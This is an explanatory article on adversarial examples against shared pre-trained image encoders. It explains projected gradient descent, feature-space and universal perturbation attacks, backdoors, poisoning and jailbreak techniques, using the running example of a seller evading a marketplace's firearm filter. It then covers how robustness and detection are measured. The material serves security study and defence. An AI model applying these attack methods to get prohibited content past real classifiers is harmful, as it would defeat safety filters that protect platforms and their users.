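# Detecting adversarial inputs to shared pre-trained models and measuring their robustness

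## Adversarial inputs and shared pre-trained models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the usual example, an attacker changes a photograph's pixels too slightly for a person to notice, and an image classifier (a program that sorts pictures into categories) puts the photograph in the wrong category. Researchers showed in 2004 that spammers could evade simple spam filters in a similar way, and in 2013 two groups independently found a general method for producing adversarial examples against neural networks.

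Training a large neural network from scratch is expensive, so many organisations download and adapt the same published model. An attacker can also download it and craft inputs that fool it. These inputs often fool the systems derived from the model as well, so the attacker does not need access to those systems to craft them.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as NIST AI 100-2, provides the vocabulary for such attacks. It classifies them by the stage at which the attacker acts, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker controls and knows. Adversarial examples belong to the class called evasion, in which the attacker alters only the inputs to a trained model. Most research on evasion through shared models concerns image encoders and vision-language encoders (models that process pictures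 and text together), and its results do not necessarily hold for other kinds of model.

### The definition and the perturbation budget

Imagine an online marketplace that bans the sale of firearms. It runs every listing photograph through a classifier f with two possible answers, "allowed" and "prohibited". A seller has a photograph x of a pistol, whose correct label y is "prohibited", and the classifier gets it right: f(x) = y. The seller now adds a change δ to the picture. The altered picture x + δ is an adversarial example if two conditions hold:

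f(x + δ) ≠ y  and  ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The symbol ‖δ‖ is the size of the change under an agreed distance measure, or norm. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. Without a budget, the definition would count replacing the pistol with a teapot as a successful attack, even though the classifier would be right to call the teapot allowed.

A common budget for images is ε = 8/255 under the ℓ∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any single value in the image. A digital colour image stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. Software usually rescales these to between 0 and 1, so one level of brightness becomes 1/255. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change each value by up to eight levels, about 3% of the full range, so a value of 120 could become anything from 112 to 128. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such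 values, and the attacker can change all of them at once, raising some and lowering others. A person sees at most a faint grain, but the effects of these coordinated changes add up in the classifier.

A budget of 8/255 means little unless its norm is given. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the summed squares of all the changes. Under ℓ2, an attacker with this budget could change one colour value by eight levels, or all 150,528 values by about a fiftieth of a level each.

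Real attackers need not stay within either norm. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages, in which investigators examined 4,600 samples that the detector's image classifier had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking and blurring rather than by mathematical optimisation. Cropping changes many pixels by far more than eight levels. Robustness at ε = 8/255 therefore applies to one well-defined kind of attacker, chosen largely because it allows exact comparison between models, and does not show how well a model handles blurred images.

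### Projected gradient descent

Somebody who does want to optimise needs a way to find δ. The standard tool is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It relies on the loss, a number that measures how far a model's output lies from the correct label. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. PGD leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture instead, in three steps:

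1. Follow the gradient of the loss. For each colour value in the picture, the gradient shows whether a small increase or a small decrease would raise the loss for the correct label.
2. Take a small step. Move every value a little way in the harmful direction, say by two levels.
3. Return to the allowed region. Any value that has strayed more than eight levels from its original goes back to the eight-level limit, and any value outside 0 to 255 goes back into that range. This is the projection that gives the method its name.

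The attacker then repeats the three steps, often dozens of times. In symbols, each round computes

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y)) ]

where L is the loss, ∇ₓ its gradient with respect to the picture, α the step size and Π the projection. Suppose a colour value starts at 120 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards. It goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128. The fifth step takes it to 130 and the projection puts it back at 128. Other values change direction along the way, because the gradient changes as the picture does.

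The formula increases the loss, although the method's name refers to descent. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer lowers the loss for that answer, while an attacker who will accept any error raises the loss for the right one. When there are only two possible answers, as at the marketplace, these approaches are equivalent. The fast gradient sign method, an older related attack, takes only one step. It needs less computation, but a model that withstands it may still fail against an attack that takes many steps.

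Projected gradient descent (PGD) needs a gradient, and computing one exactly requires the model's weights. It also needs an input that can change by small amounts, such as the brightness of a pixel. Words are discrete, so attacks on text have to search among possible substitutions while preserving the meaning of the sentence.

### Encoders, heads and how organisations reuse them

The marketplace probably did not train its whole classifier itself. *An Empirical Study of Artifacts and Security Risks in the Pre-trained Model Supply Chain* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual arrangement, in which a provider trains a network on a large dataset and publishes its weights and architecture (the layout of the network). Another organisation then keeps the layers that extract information from the input, attaches a new output layer and trains the result on its own data.

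The organisation keeps the encoder, which some papers call a backbone, and adds a new head. The encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called its features, and pictures with similar content tend to have features that lie close together. The head turns the features into a prediction and may be as small as a single layer. The downstream model is f(x) = h(E(x)), where E is the encoder and h is the head. The marketplace downloads E, collects a few thousand of its own listing photographs with correct labels, and trains h to tell prohibited items from permitted ones.

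It can then freeze the encoder E, so that training changes only the head and the encoder's weights stay exactly as published. This takes little compute, and one copy of the encoder can serve several heads, perhaps one for firearms and another for counterfeit handbags. Alternatively, it can use full fine-tuning, which continues training through every layer and shifts all the encoder's weights away from their published values. Full fine-tuning takes more compute and often gives better accuracy on the local task. Other methods fall in between, such as adding small trainable parts to an encoder that otherwise stays fixed.

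Models can be reused over several generations. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced the parentage of models in a collection of 1.86 million. One language model from IBM had 146 derivatives over five generations, although only two of its eighteen direct derivatives had derivatives of their own. Models two or more rounds of derivation away from their base account for only 7% of downloads, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025).

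### Model hubs and what a downloader knows

Organisations find these encoders on model hubs, which Jiang and colleagues define as collections of pre-trained models and datasets organised by problem domain. They distinguish open hubs, where anyone may publish, from gated hubs, which restrict contributions, and commercial hubs, which carry only the owner's models. Hugging Face, an open hub, is the largest. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 2 million public models and 13 million users in a March 2026 review. The analyst firm theCUBE Research reports that the number of public model repositories grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million between January and August 2026.

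By Hugging Face's own count, its 200 most downloaded models, about 0.01% of the total, account for 49.6% of all downloads. Many other models are derived from a few families. Constellation Research quotes a later Hugging Face report that lists 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, and 82,506 of Google's models. Language models dominate such lists, but image classifiers are also heavily used. The most downloaded model in the data of Laufer and colleagues was a classifier that detects explicit images, a task similar to that of the marketplace's firearm filter.

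A downloader receives the weights and the architecture, and so can run, inspect and attack the model. Information about the model's history is less complete. Its main source is the model card, a description written by the publisher. Laufer and colleagues found a card for 67% of models, with a median length of about 238 words, and models derived from another model tend to have shorter cards than their parent. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 1.82 million models in which 96% had at least one critical metadata field missing or wrong, and another of 159,000 models in which only 14% disclosed their training datasets. *Learning From the Best* (2026) cites a comparison in which the 1,000 most downloaded models scored higher on documentation quality than the 1,000 least downloaded, though other work it covers found that cards vary widely in how they cover evaluation and limitations.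 A company that wants to know how an encoder behaves under attack should therefore expect to measure it.

### What the attacker knows

Vassilev and colleagues divide attackers by their knowledge of the target:

- A white-box attacker knows everything: the architecture, the weights, the training data and any defences. Few real attackers are so well informed, but testers assume this position because it shows the worst case.
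- A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the model works and can only send inputs and observe the answers. A seller who uploads variant after variant of a photograph and watches which ones get through is in this position. The better recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.
- A grey-box attacker knows part of the system. The taxonomy's examples include knowing the architecture without the weights, and knowing the feature representation, the form in which the system encodes its inputs.

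Publishing an encoder gives attackers of every downstream model grey-box rather than black-box access. The seller can download E and compute gradients through it on a home computer without querying the marketplace. Only the head, the local training data and any later changes to the encoder remain hidden. If the marketplace froze the encoder, the seller's copy is identical to the one in the target model. If it fine-tuned the whole encoder, the seller still has the starting point, whose usefulness depends on how far training moved the weights. The marketplace cannot prevent this by keeping its own model secret, because the provider has already released the encoder. In federated learning, where several parties keep their data local and exchange model updates, a participant may know even more about the model.

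The seller has to work out which encoder the marketplace uses. This can be trivial for a downstream model on a public hub, since Hugging Face's metadata has a tag that names the parent model. For a private system the seller has to guess, but downloads are concentrated enough that a short list of popular encoders will cover a good share of the possibilities. Download counts are a rough guide to deployment, however, because automated systems inflate them, as Hugging Face acknowledges. If a provider offers its encoder only as a paid online service, the attacker cannot get the weights or use them to compute exact gradients.

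### Other ways for the same classifier to fail

Several other problems can make the firearm filter pass a pistol or otherwise harm the filter's owner. They require different defences, which a detector of adversarial examples generally cannot replace.

Poisoned training data makes the filter wrong before it goes into service. If the marketplace trains its head on categories that sellers supplied, and a group of sellers has labelled hundreds of pistols as toys, the filter learns a wrong rule and passes ordinary, unaltered photographs of pistols. The remedy is to clean the data and train again. An adversarial example can cause an error even if the training data is flawless, and the error appears only on the altered picture.

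A backdoor combines tampering during training with a signal in the input. The attacker puts a small orange sticker into some training photographs of pistols and labels them "allowed". The finished filter works normally except that it allows pictures of pistols with the sticker. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training data and test inputs. Someone could also plant the backdoor in the published encoder, and researchers have built backdoors that survive fine-tuning of a network's last few layers. Unlike δ, which exploits sensitivities that remain after honest training, the sticker works because someone trained the model to respond to it.

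Malicious code in a model file can do harm without any input photograph. Many models are stored in Python's pickle format, which can include instructions that the computer executes as soon as someone loads the file. For example, ransomware could start when the marketplace's engineer loads the encoder, however accurate the encoder is. Gilkarov and Dubin (2025), in *Zero-Trust Artificial Intelligence Model Security Based on Moving Target Defense*, cite an estimate that about 55% of the models on Hugging Face use pickle-based formats, and a report that the hub marks suspicious files as unsafe without blocking their download. Scanning files or switching to a safer format addresses this danger but doesn't stop adversarial examples, which work even when the file contains no malicious code.

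Out-of-distribution inputs come from conditions different from those that produced the training data. For example, a filter trained on well-lit product shots might miss a pistol photographed at night through a fogged display case, even though nobody designed the picture to fool it. An adversarial example is designed to cause an error, but it can lie within eight brightness levels of a typical product shot. A detector that looks for unusual inputs may therefore flag the foggy photograph and miss the adversarial example.

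Jailbreak prompts, which get a chatbot to produce material that its developer meant it to refuse, fit the definition less closely. Like adversarial examples, they are deliberate and arrive at the time of use, and some attackers find them with gradients. But a jailbreak need not stay close to any harmless original. Its author may invent a long role-play or encode the request in base64, a scheme for writing data as plain characters. Without an original x, there is no δ to measure, so a budget such as 8/255 does not apply.

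## How an attack on a shared encoder reaches the models built on it

When several organisations freeze the same encoder and add their own heads, all the heads receive the same features. An attacker can compute a small change to a picture that shifts these features substantially for every head, without knowing what any of the heads does. Fine-tuning the encoder makes the attack less effective against the resulting model, though published experiments disagree about how much.

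### A toy encoder with three heads

Consider an encoder that takes a picture of 100 pixels, each with a brightness xᵢ between 0 and 1, and turns it into a single feature:

z = (1/10) Σ wᵢxᵢ

Each weight wᵢ is either +1 or −1. Suppose a picture has z = 0.25. The attacker knows the weights from downloading the encoder, so she darkens every pixel with weight +1 by 0.03 and brightens every pixel with weight −1 by the same amount. Each of the 100 changes lowers the sum by 0.03, so z falls by (1/10) × 100 × 0.03 = 0.3, from 0.25 to −0.05. A change of 0.03 is slightly less than eight brightness levels, so it fits within a budget of 8/255.

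Three organisations have built heads on this encoder. Each head outputs "prohibited" when z is above its threshold, and the thresholds are 0, 0.1 and −0.2. The attack lowers z from 0.25 to −0.05, which switches the first two heads to "allowed" but not the third. To flip the third head as well, the attacker would have to lower z by more than 0.45 in total, which requires changing each pixel by more than 0.045, or about 11.5 brightness levels.

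The attack works because the attacker uses the weights to choose the direction of each change. If the attacker had changed each pixel by 0.03 in a random direction, most of the changes would have cancelled out, and z would typically have moved by about 0.03 instead of 0.3. For an image with n values, the coordinated shift grows in proportion to n and the random one in proportion to √n, so the gap widens as images get larger. With the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image, the coordinated change typically moves z about 388 times as far as the random one. For small changes, real encoders behave enough like simple sums for the gradient to be a useful guide.

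Suppose one organisation fine-tunes the encoder, and 10 of the 100 weights change sign. The attacker still computes her change from the published weights, so 90 pixels push z down, 10 push it up, and the shift shrinks from 0.3 to 0.24. If the picture still starts at 0.25, it ends at 0.01, which flips a head with a threshold at 0.1 but no longer flips one with a threshold at 0. If the organisation had chosen its weights independently, about half would match the published ones in sign, and the shift would be close to zero.

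A real encoder outputs hundreds or thousands of features, and the attacker may not know which of them a head uses. Most of the attacks below therefore move the features as far as possible in whatever direction the encoder allows.

### Attacks on transfer learning in 2020

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, tested whether a classifier is easier to attack when it is built from a model the attacker knows. They trained a source model on 60,000 handwritten digits from one collection, then trained classifiers on only 74 labelled pictures from a second collection. One classifier started from the source model's weights and another from random weights. The attacker knew the source model but could not query the classifiers. She used the fast gradient sign method to alter pictures so that the source model's loss for the correct digit increased, then gave the altered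 pictures to the classifiers.

When the attack could change each pixel by up to about 16 brightness levels, the fine-tuned classifier got 17.53% of the altered digits right, while the one trained from scratch stayed above 80%. Zhang and colleagues also tested source and target models that had been trained separately from the same third model. That target got 70.59% right, so sharing a starting model with the source exposed it far less than being fine-tuned from the source would have.

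In the same experiments, fine-tuned classifiers withstood white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full access to the classifier, better than classifiers trained from scratch. On one task, accuracy under attack was 84.96% with fine-tuning and 50.86% without. These results come from the one-step attack, though. On the 74-picture task, examples transferred from the source model fooled the fine-tuned classifier more often than examples made on the classifier itself. A strong white-box attack should succeed at least as often as a transferred one, since the attacker could use the transferred example. The white-box figures therefore probably overstate the robustness of the fine-tuned models.

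This attack also required the source and target to have the same categories, here the ten digits. A published encoder often has no categories at all. Chin, Zhang and Marculescu (2020), in *Renofeation*, used an attack by Rezaei and colleagues that works on features instead:

minimise ‖E(x + δ) − t‖²  subject to  ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here E(x + δ) is the list of features just before the classification layer, and t is an artificial target list with 1,000 in its first place and zeros elsewhere. The attacker pushes the first feature towards this extremely high value and the rest towards zero, expecting any head trained on ordinary features to respond badly. She needs the published model and the picture, but no knowledge of the downstream task.

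Rezaei and colleagues designed the attack for downstream models that retrain only the last layer. Chin and colleagues tested whether it also worked after full fine-tuning, using one small encoder and five tasks. Among pictures that the downstream model had classified correctly before the attack, the attack fooled the model on 86% to 96% when the organisation had trained only the head, 14% to 89% after full fine-tuning, and 3% to 7% when it had trained the whole network from scratch. Across methods and tasks, the attack succeeded less often the further the downstream model was from the published one, measured in either weights or features.

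After full fine-tuning, the attack's success varied widely by task. It succeeded on 89% of dog pictures but only 14% of flower pictures. Compared with training the head alone, full fine-tuning had raised accuracy on unaltered flower pictures by about seven points and slightly lowered it on unaltered dog pictures. This fits the idea that the published encoder already suited dogs and had to change more for flowers, although two tasks are weak evidence.

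Chin and colleagues state a perturbation budget of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 102 brightness levels, a change anyone would notice. Their results help compare ways of tuning a model, but they do not show how often an attack too subtle to notice would succeed. On a task of recognising human actions, training from scratch gave only 51.90% accuracy on unaltered pictures, compared with 77.19% for full fine-tuning.

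### One perturbation for every picture

An attacker can compute an adversarial perturbation before any downstream model exists. In *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), Ban and Dong gave the attacker the encoder and its pre-training images, but no information about the downstream task, its data or the fine-tuned weights. They computed a universal perturbation, a single δ that the attacker can add to any image.

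Ban and Dong first measured how much each layer's weights changed during fine-tuning and found that later layers changed more than early ones. Early layers respond to edges and textures, which nearly all photographs contain, so a new task gives little reason to change them. Ban and Dong therefore aimed at the first layer and looked for the δ that makes its outputs as large as possible:

maximise the average of ‖E₁(x + δ)‖² over pictures x  subject to  ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 0.05

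The inflated values in E₁, the first layer's output, pass into the later layers and obscure details that a fine-tuned model needs, such as the tyres and lamps in a picture of a car. Downstream pictures can differ from the pre-training pictures in brightness and contrast, so Ban and Dong also computed the perturbation δ on random noise with varied brightness and contrast.

One test covered three encoders, each fine-tuned for ten tasks. With the adversarial perturbation added, the average error rate was 72.20% and 77.80% for two convolutional networks (an older design that scans a picture with small filters) and 95.30% for a vision transformer (a newer design that cuts the picture into patches and processes them together). For one of the convolutional networks, the rate ranged from 11.40% to 94.99% across tasks, so the attack nearly failed on some of them. All these rates include pictures that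 the models would have misclassified without the perturbation.

Different attacks worked best on the published model and on the models built on it. An older universal attack, aimed at the predictions of one of the convolutional networks, caused errors on 88.14% of pictures from the pre-training dataset but only 43.86% on average downstream. The simplest version of Ban and Dong's attack caused errors on 37.44% of pictures from the pre-training dataset and 66.95% downstream. A provider that tests only its published model could therefore miss the attacks that work best on the models its users build.

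Longer fine-tuning did not reliably protect against the attack. On one task, after five rounds of training, a model correctly classified 95.38% of unaltered pictures and 55.02% of altered ones. By round 19, its accuracy had risen to 97.01% on unaltered pictures but fallen to 28.96% on altered ones. If only distance from the published weights mattered, the later model should have been harder to fool.

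Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, gave a name to adversarial examples that an attacker makes from the shared encoder alone, without knowing the downstream task. Their method, AdvEncoder, does not need the pre-training data. The attacker collects a substitute set of pictures and trains a generator, a second neural network that turns a fixed block of random noise into a universal perturbation. Training rewards the generator for:

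- moving the features of each altered picture away from those of the original
- changing the picture's high-frequency content, meaning its fine texture, which image classifiers rely on heavily
- keeping the overall change small

The attack uses texture instead of labels as its guide. Zhou and colleagues found that a picture could move a long way in feature space and still stay in its original category, and that changing its texture made it more likely to cross into another.

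They tested encoders from fourteen pre-training methods with a perturbation budget of 10/255. In one demanding setting, the encoders were pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the downstream task was to recognise German traffic signs. The attacker's substitute pictures came from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten everyday categories. The perturbation succeeded on 64% to 82% of pictures, depending on the encoder. Some of the eight settings were easier for the attacker, including two in which her substitute pictures came from the same dataset as the downstream task.

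AdvEncoder can also produce a patch, a visible square that covers 3% of the picture. The patch's average success rate ranged from 78% to 95% across encoders. A patch can change its pixels by any amount, so these figures don't measure robustness at ε = 10/255. In a separate test on one type of encoder, Zhou and colleagues report that both forms of the attack remained effective after full fine-tuning. The attack also harmed an image search system, where one perturbation lowered retrieval accuracy from 81.03% to 23.26%.

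### Downstream Transfer Attack

A universal perturbation has to work on every picture, which limits how well it can work on any one of them. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) computes a separate change for each picture. The attacker has the published encoder and the picture she wants to alter, but does not know how the organisation fine-tuned its model. The marketplace seller who wants to get one particular photograph through a filter is in this position.

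The attack uses cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity of two lists of numbers is 1 when their directions match and 0 when they are at right angles. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 0.96, and (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. A vision transformer represents a picture as a sequence of such lists, called tokens, typically 197 of them with 768 numbers each. Zheng and colleagues compared each token of the altered picture with the same token of the original, averaged the similarities and used projected gradient descent to lower the average.

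The attacker also has to choose which layer to target. The most sensitive layers were early in one encoder, in the middle of another and near the end of a third, depending on how the provider had trained it. The attack therefore starts with the first layer and stops if the average similarity falls below 0.25. Otherwise, the attacker targets all the layers in the last two-thirds of the network together, picks the four where similarity fell most and repeats the attack on those.

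With an attack budget of 10/255, the average error rate over three encoders and ten tasks was 93.11% after full fine-tuning. Zheng and colleagues also tested LoRA and AdaptFormer, which keep the published weights fixed and train small additions, and found average error rates of 95.22% and 95.32%. These rates again include pictures that the model would have misclassified without an attack. Full fine-tuning helped much more in some combinations of encoder and task than the averages suggest. For one encoder on a house-number reading task, the error rate was 37.09% after full fine-tuning and 90.28% with AdaptFormer.

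Zheng and colleagues ran Ban and Dong's attack on the same fully fine-tuned models. It reached 94.74% on the encoder whose early layers were sensitive, but only 34.39% and 23.02% on the other two, so the strong results of 2022 depended partly on the choice of encoder. Larger encoders were also more robust. Across four tasks, the new attack's average rate fell from 93.07% on a small vision transformer to 75.25% on a large one.

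### What an attacker gains from the training details

In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) varied what the attacker knows, whereas the three papers from 2022 to 2024 each aimed at a stronger attack. They trained 352 image classifiers from 21 families of published encoders, all pre-trained on unlabelled images. The four datasets were CIFAR-10, the similar CIFAR-100 with a hundred categories, a set of pet breeds and a set of flowers. They trained either the head alone or the whole network, with a head of one or three layers, which gave four tuning variants.

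Arakelyan and colleagues used each classifier in turn as the target. They made adversarial examples on a surrogate, another model from the same encoder that stands in for the target, and tested them on the target. To simulate an attacker who knew everything about the target except its dataset, they used a surrogate that differed from it only in dataset. They made about 20,000 such comparisons. The attacks lost the most effectiveness when the surrogate and target differed in tuning mode, meaning whether training had changed the whole network or only the head. A difference in dataset had the next largest effect, and the number of layers in the head mattered little.

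They also tried a simpler attack that uses only the encoder and no surrogate. It applies projected gradient descent to raise the loss

L = 1 − cos(E(x), E(x + δ))

and so lowers the cosine similarity between the clean and altered features. The attack begins with a small random change, because the similarity of a picture to itself is exactly 1, its maximum, and the gradient there is zero. Arakelyan and colleagues report that this attack beat almost all the surrogates and came close to a white-box attack, whatever the target's tuning mode, dataset or head. On average it also changed the target's output probabilities more than the white-box attack did. This makes sense for an attacker who cannot see the decision boundary and has to move the features as far as possible.

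Arakelyan and colleagues do not state their ε, only that they took standard settings from earlier work. Their success rate counts every wrong answer, including those the target would have given without an attack. For encoders pre-trained to add colour to greyscale pictures, the average transfer success rate was 88% to 90% on CIFAR-10 and 98% to 99% on CIFAR-100, close to the 90% and 99% error rates of random guessing. The attack may have reduced good classifiers to guessing, or some of the classifiers may have been poor from the start. We can't tell which from the success rate alone.

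### Testing the claim about encoder weights

Arakelyan and colleagues conclude that an attacker with only the encoder's weights does at least as well as one who knows all of the target model's training details but lacks its final weights. They tested this on a single encoder, from which they trained two sets of models, one to serve as targets and the other as surrogates for the attacker. Both sets used the same datasets, tuning modes and heads, but different batch sizes (how many pictures the model processes between updates), so their final weights differed. The encoder-only attack did as well as attacks using the surrogates or better, with only marginal differences on pets and flowers.

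But the surrogates also started from the published encoder, so an attacker who could train them would already have its weights and would lack only the target's final weights. The experiment therefore compares an attacker who has the encoder with one who also has the training details. For this encoder, knowing those details and building a surrogate gave no advantage over attacking the features directly. Testing how useful the details are without the encoder would require surrogates that start from a different encoder, or from one the attacker trained by following the published recipe.

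The surrogate attack also used a different objective, a classification loss instead of the encoder-only attack's feature similarity, so some of the gap may come from the objective rather than from the attacker's knowledge. An attacker who knew the details could combine both objectives, which Arakelyan and colleagues did not test.

Their comparison with black-box attacks has a similar problem. They describe the encoder-only attack as stronger than a strong black-box method, Square, which tries random changes and keeps those that help. But they allowed Square only 10 queries per picture, although they report in their own review of earlier work that such attacks usually need 1,000 to 100,000. Ten queries might be realistic for a service that blocks users after a few suspicious uploads. A seller who can upload hundreds of variants can make many more queries, and the experiment doesn't show whether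 the encoder would still give her an advantage.

### How much full fine-tuning protects

Against models that had trained only the head, Arakelyan and colleagues' surrogates came close to white-box performance. Against fully fine-tuned models they did much worse, and knowing more of the training details hardly helped. The earlier studies also tested full fine-tuning, but they used different budgets and counted success differently:

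| Study | Budget in brightness levels | Pictures counted | Share misclassified after full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | about 16 | correct before the attack | 82% on one digit task |
| Chin and colleagues | 102 | correct before the attack | 14% to 89% across five tasks |
| Ban and Dong | about 13 | whole test set | 72% to 95%, the ten-task averages of three encoders |
| Zheng and colleagues | 10 | whole test set | 93%, averaged over ten tasks and three encoders |

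Chin and colleagues allowed the largest changes by far, but their attack averaged about 56% across the five tasks. One likely reason is that it targets the last features before the head, which depend on the layers that fine-tuning changes most. Ban and Dong targeted the layers that change least, and Zheng and colleagues searched for the most sensitive ones. The choice of layer cannot fully explain the difference, because Arakelyan and colleagues' encoder-only attack also targets the final features and, by their account, still worked on fully fine-tuned models. The studies also used different encoders, and Zheng and colleagues' main results come only from vision transformers.

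Full fine-tuning protects a model against attacks that imitate its predictions, but much less against attacks on the encoder's features. An organisation cannot choose which of these an attacker will use, so ordinary fine-tuning is not a reliable defence. This conclusion does not cover fine-tuning methods designed for robustness.

### What this means for sharing models

Arakelyan and colleagues conclude that public encoders are a critical security concern and call for stricter practices in sharing them, especially in disclosing training details. The evidence supports part of this, since attacks computed from the encoder alone often succeed, particularly against downstream models that keep the encoder frozen.

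If the encoder alone is enough for a good attack, as their results suggest, an organisation gains little by keeping its dataset and the shape of its model's head secret. Hiding which encoder it used could help more, although an attacker who guesses wrong may still succeed. Zhou and colleagues found that perturbations made on one encoder could work on models built from another, even when the two encoders were trained on different data or by different methods.

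Whether providers should stop publishing encoders depends on how much harder attacks would become if they did. To measure that, a study would have to compare an attacker who has the encoder with one who does not, giving both the same realistic number of queries. An allowance of 10 queries is too small to settle the question. The study would also have to account for what failed attempts lead to. Arakelyan and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Katzir and Elovici, which found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular adversarial example will transfer to an unseen model. A high average success rate is enough for an attacker who can keep trying, but a seller who loses her account after one rejected photograph takes a larger risk, because she cannot tell in advance whether her picture will fail.

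## How detection and robustness are measured

The studies of attacks on shared encoders reported error rates from 14% to 95% after full fine-tuning, partly because they counted errors differently. A detector can miss adversarial inputs or flag clean ones, and a single number may not show how often it does each.

### Accuracy with and without an attack

Benign accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a model classifies correctly. For N test pictures xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ,

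BA = (1/N) Σ 1{f(xᵢ) = yᵢ}

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false. Robust accuracy applies a stricter condition to each picture:

RA(ε) = (1/N) Σ 1{f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε}

A picture counts toward robust accuracy only if no allowed change makes the model answer wrongly. The allowed changes include no change at all (δ = 0), so robust accuracy can never exceed benign accuracy.

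Testers cannot try every δ, because with a budget of 8/255 each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour picture can take up to 17 levels, which gives up to 17 to the power of 150,528 possible pictures. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, note that calculating robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard (no known method solves it efficiently in general) even for networks with a single layer. Testers therefore run an attack and count the pictures that the model still classifies correctly. An attack that fools the model proves that the picture is not robust, but if the attack fails, a better one might still succeed. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is.

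Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy. Certified methods give a lower bound by proving that no change within the budget can alter the answer for a given picture. One classifier on the public leaderboard RobustBench has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy of 32.64% under the leaderboard's standard attack, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 points. But its benign accuracy is only 44.73%. For most models, the provable accuracy is far below the accuracy measured under attack, and researchers usually report only the upper bound.

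Both accuracies are averages over categories, and robustness can differ a lot between them. Croce and colleagues found this on CIFAR-10, where robustness was especially low for pictures of deer. At the marketplace, only sellers of prohibited goods have a reason to attack the filter. If a test set has 950 allowed and 50 prohibited items, the filter could reach a robust accuracy of 95% while letting every prohibited item through. The marketplace should therefore measure robust accuracy on prohibited items separately. Averages over the parties that jointly run a model can mislead in the same way.

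### What counts as a successful attack

The attack success rate describes the same test from the attacker's side, but papers define it in at least three ways. Suppose a classifier sorts 100 listing photographs into ten categories and gets 80 right. An attack makes 50 of those 80 wrong. Of the 20 that were already wrong, 15 keep the same wrong answer and five change to another wrong one.

- Counting every wrong answer after the attack gives (50 + 20)/100 = 70%.
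- Counting only pictures that the model had classified correctly gives 50/80 = 62.5%.
- Counting every changed answer gives (50 + 5)/100 = 55%.

If the attacker does nothing at all, the success rate is 20% by the count of wrong answers and zero by the other two.

Arakelyan and colleagues count every wrong answer. They use separate names for success on the surrogate s, with which the attacker makes the altered picture x′, and success on the target f:

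attack success rate = (1/N) Σ 1{s(x′ᵢ) ≠ yᵢ}

transfer success rate = (1/N) Σ 1{f(x′ᵢ) ≠ yᵢ}

An attack can have a high success rate on the surrogate but a low transfer success rate. In a white-box attack, the surrogate and the target are the same model, so the two rates are equal.

Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, count changed answers. Their defence combines two encoders that they trained on adversarial examples with one that they trained only on unaltered pictures. They tested it with and without the encoder trained on unaltered pictures, on a task with ten kinds of animal:

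| Version | Benign accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three encoders | 91.66% | 74.71% | 21.99% |
| Without the encoder trained on unaltered pictures | 84.51% | 72.47% | 19.36% |

The version with all three encoders is better by robust accuracy and worse by attack success rate. It classified more pictures correctly before the attack, so there were more correct answers for the attack to change. Its accuracy fell by about 17 points, compared with 12 for the smaller version. An organisation that wants correct answers under attack should use robust accuracy, because attack success rate measures stability, and a filter that answered "allowed" to every picture would have a perfect score of zero.

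### True positives, false positives and AUROC

Most detectors give each input a score s(x), with higher scores for more suspicious inputs, and flag the input if the score exceeds a threshold τ. Two rates describe the result:

true positive rate = share of adversarial inputs with s(x) > τ

false positive rate = share of unaltered inputs with s(x) > τ

Lowering the threshold catches more adversarial inputs and also flags more innocent ones. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold gives the ROC curve, and AUROC is the area under it. It has a simple interpretation:

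AUROC = P(s(adversarial) > s(clean)) + ½ P(s(adversarial) = s(clean))

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial input scores above a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. Suppose two adversarial pictures score 0.9 and 0.6, and two clean ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The adversarial picture scores higher in three of the four pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

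None of these measures depends on how common adversarial inputs are, but the usefulness of an alarm does. Suppose the marketplace receives 100,000 photographs a day, of which 100 are adversarial, and its detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. The detector flags 95 of the adversarial photographs and 4,995 of the 99,900 others, so fewer than one in fifty of its 5,090 alarms are correct. If a moderator spends a minute on each alarm, checking one day's alarms takes about 85 hours.

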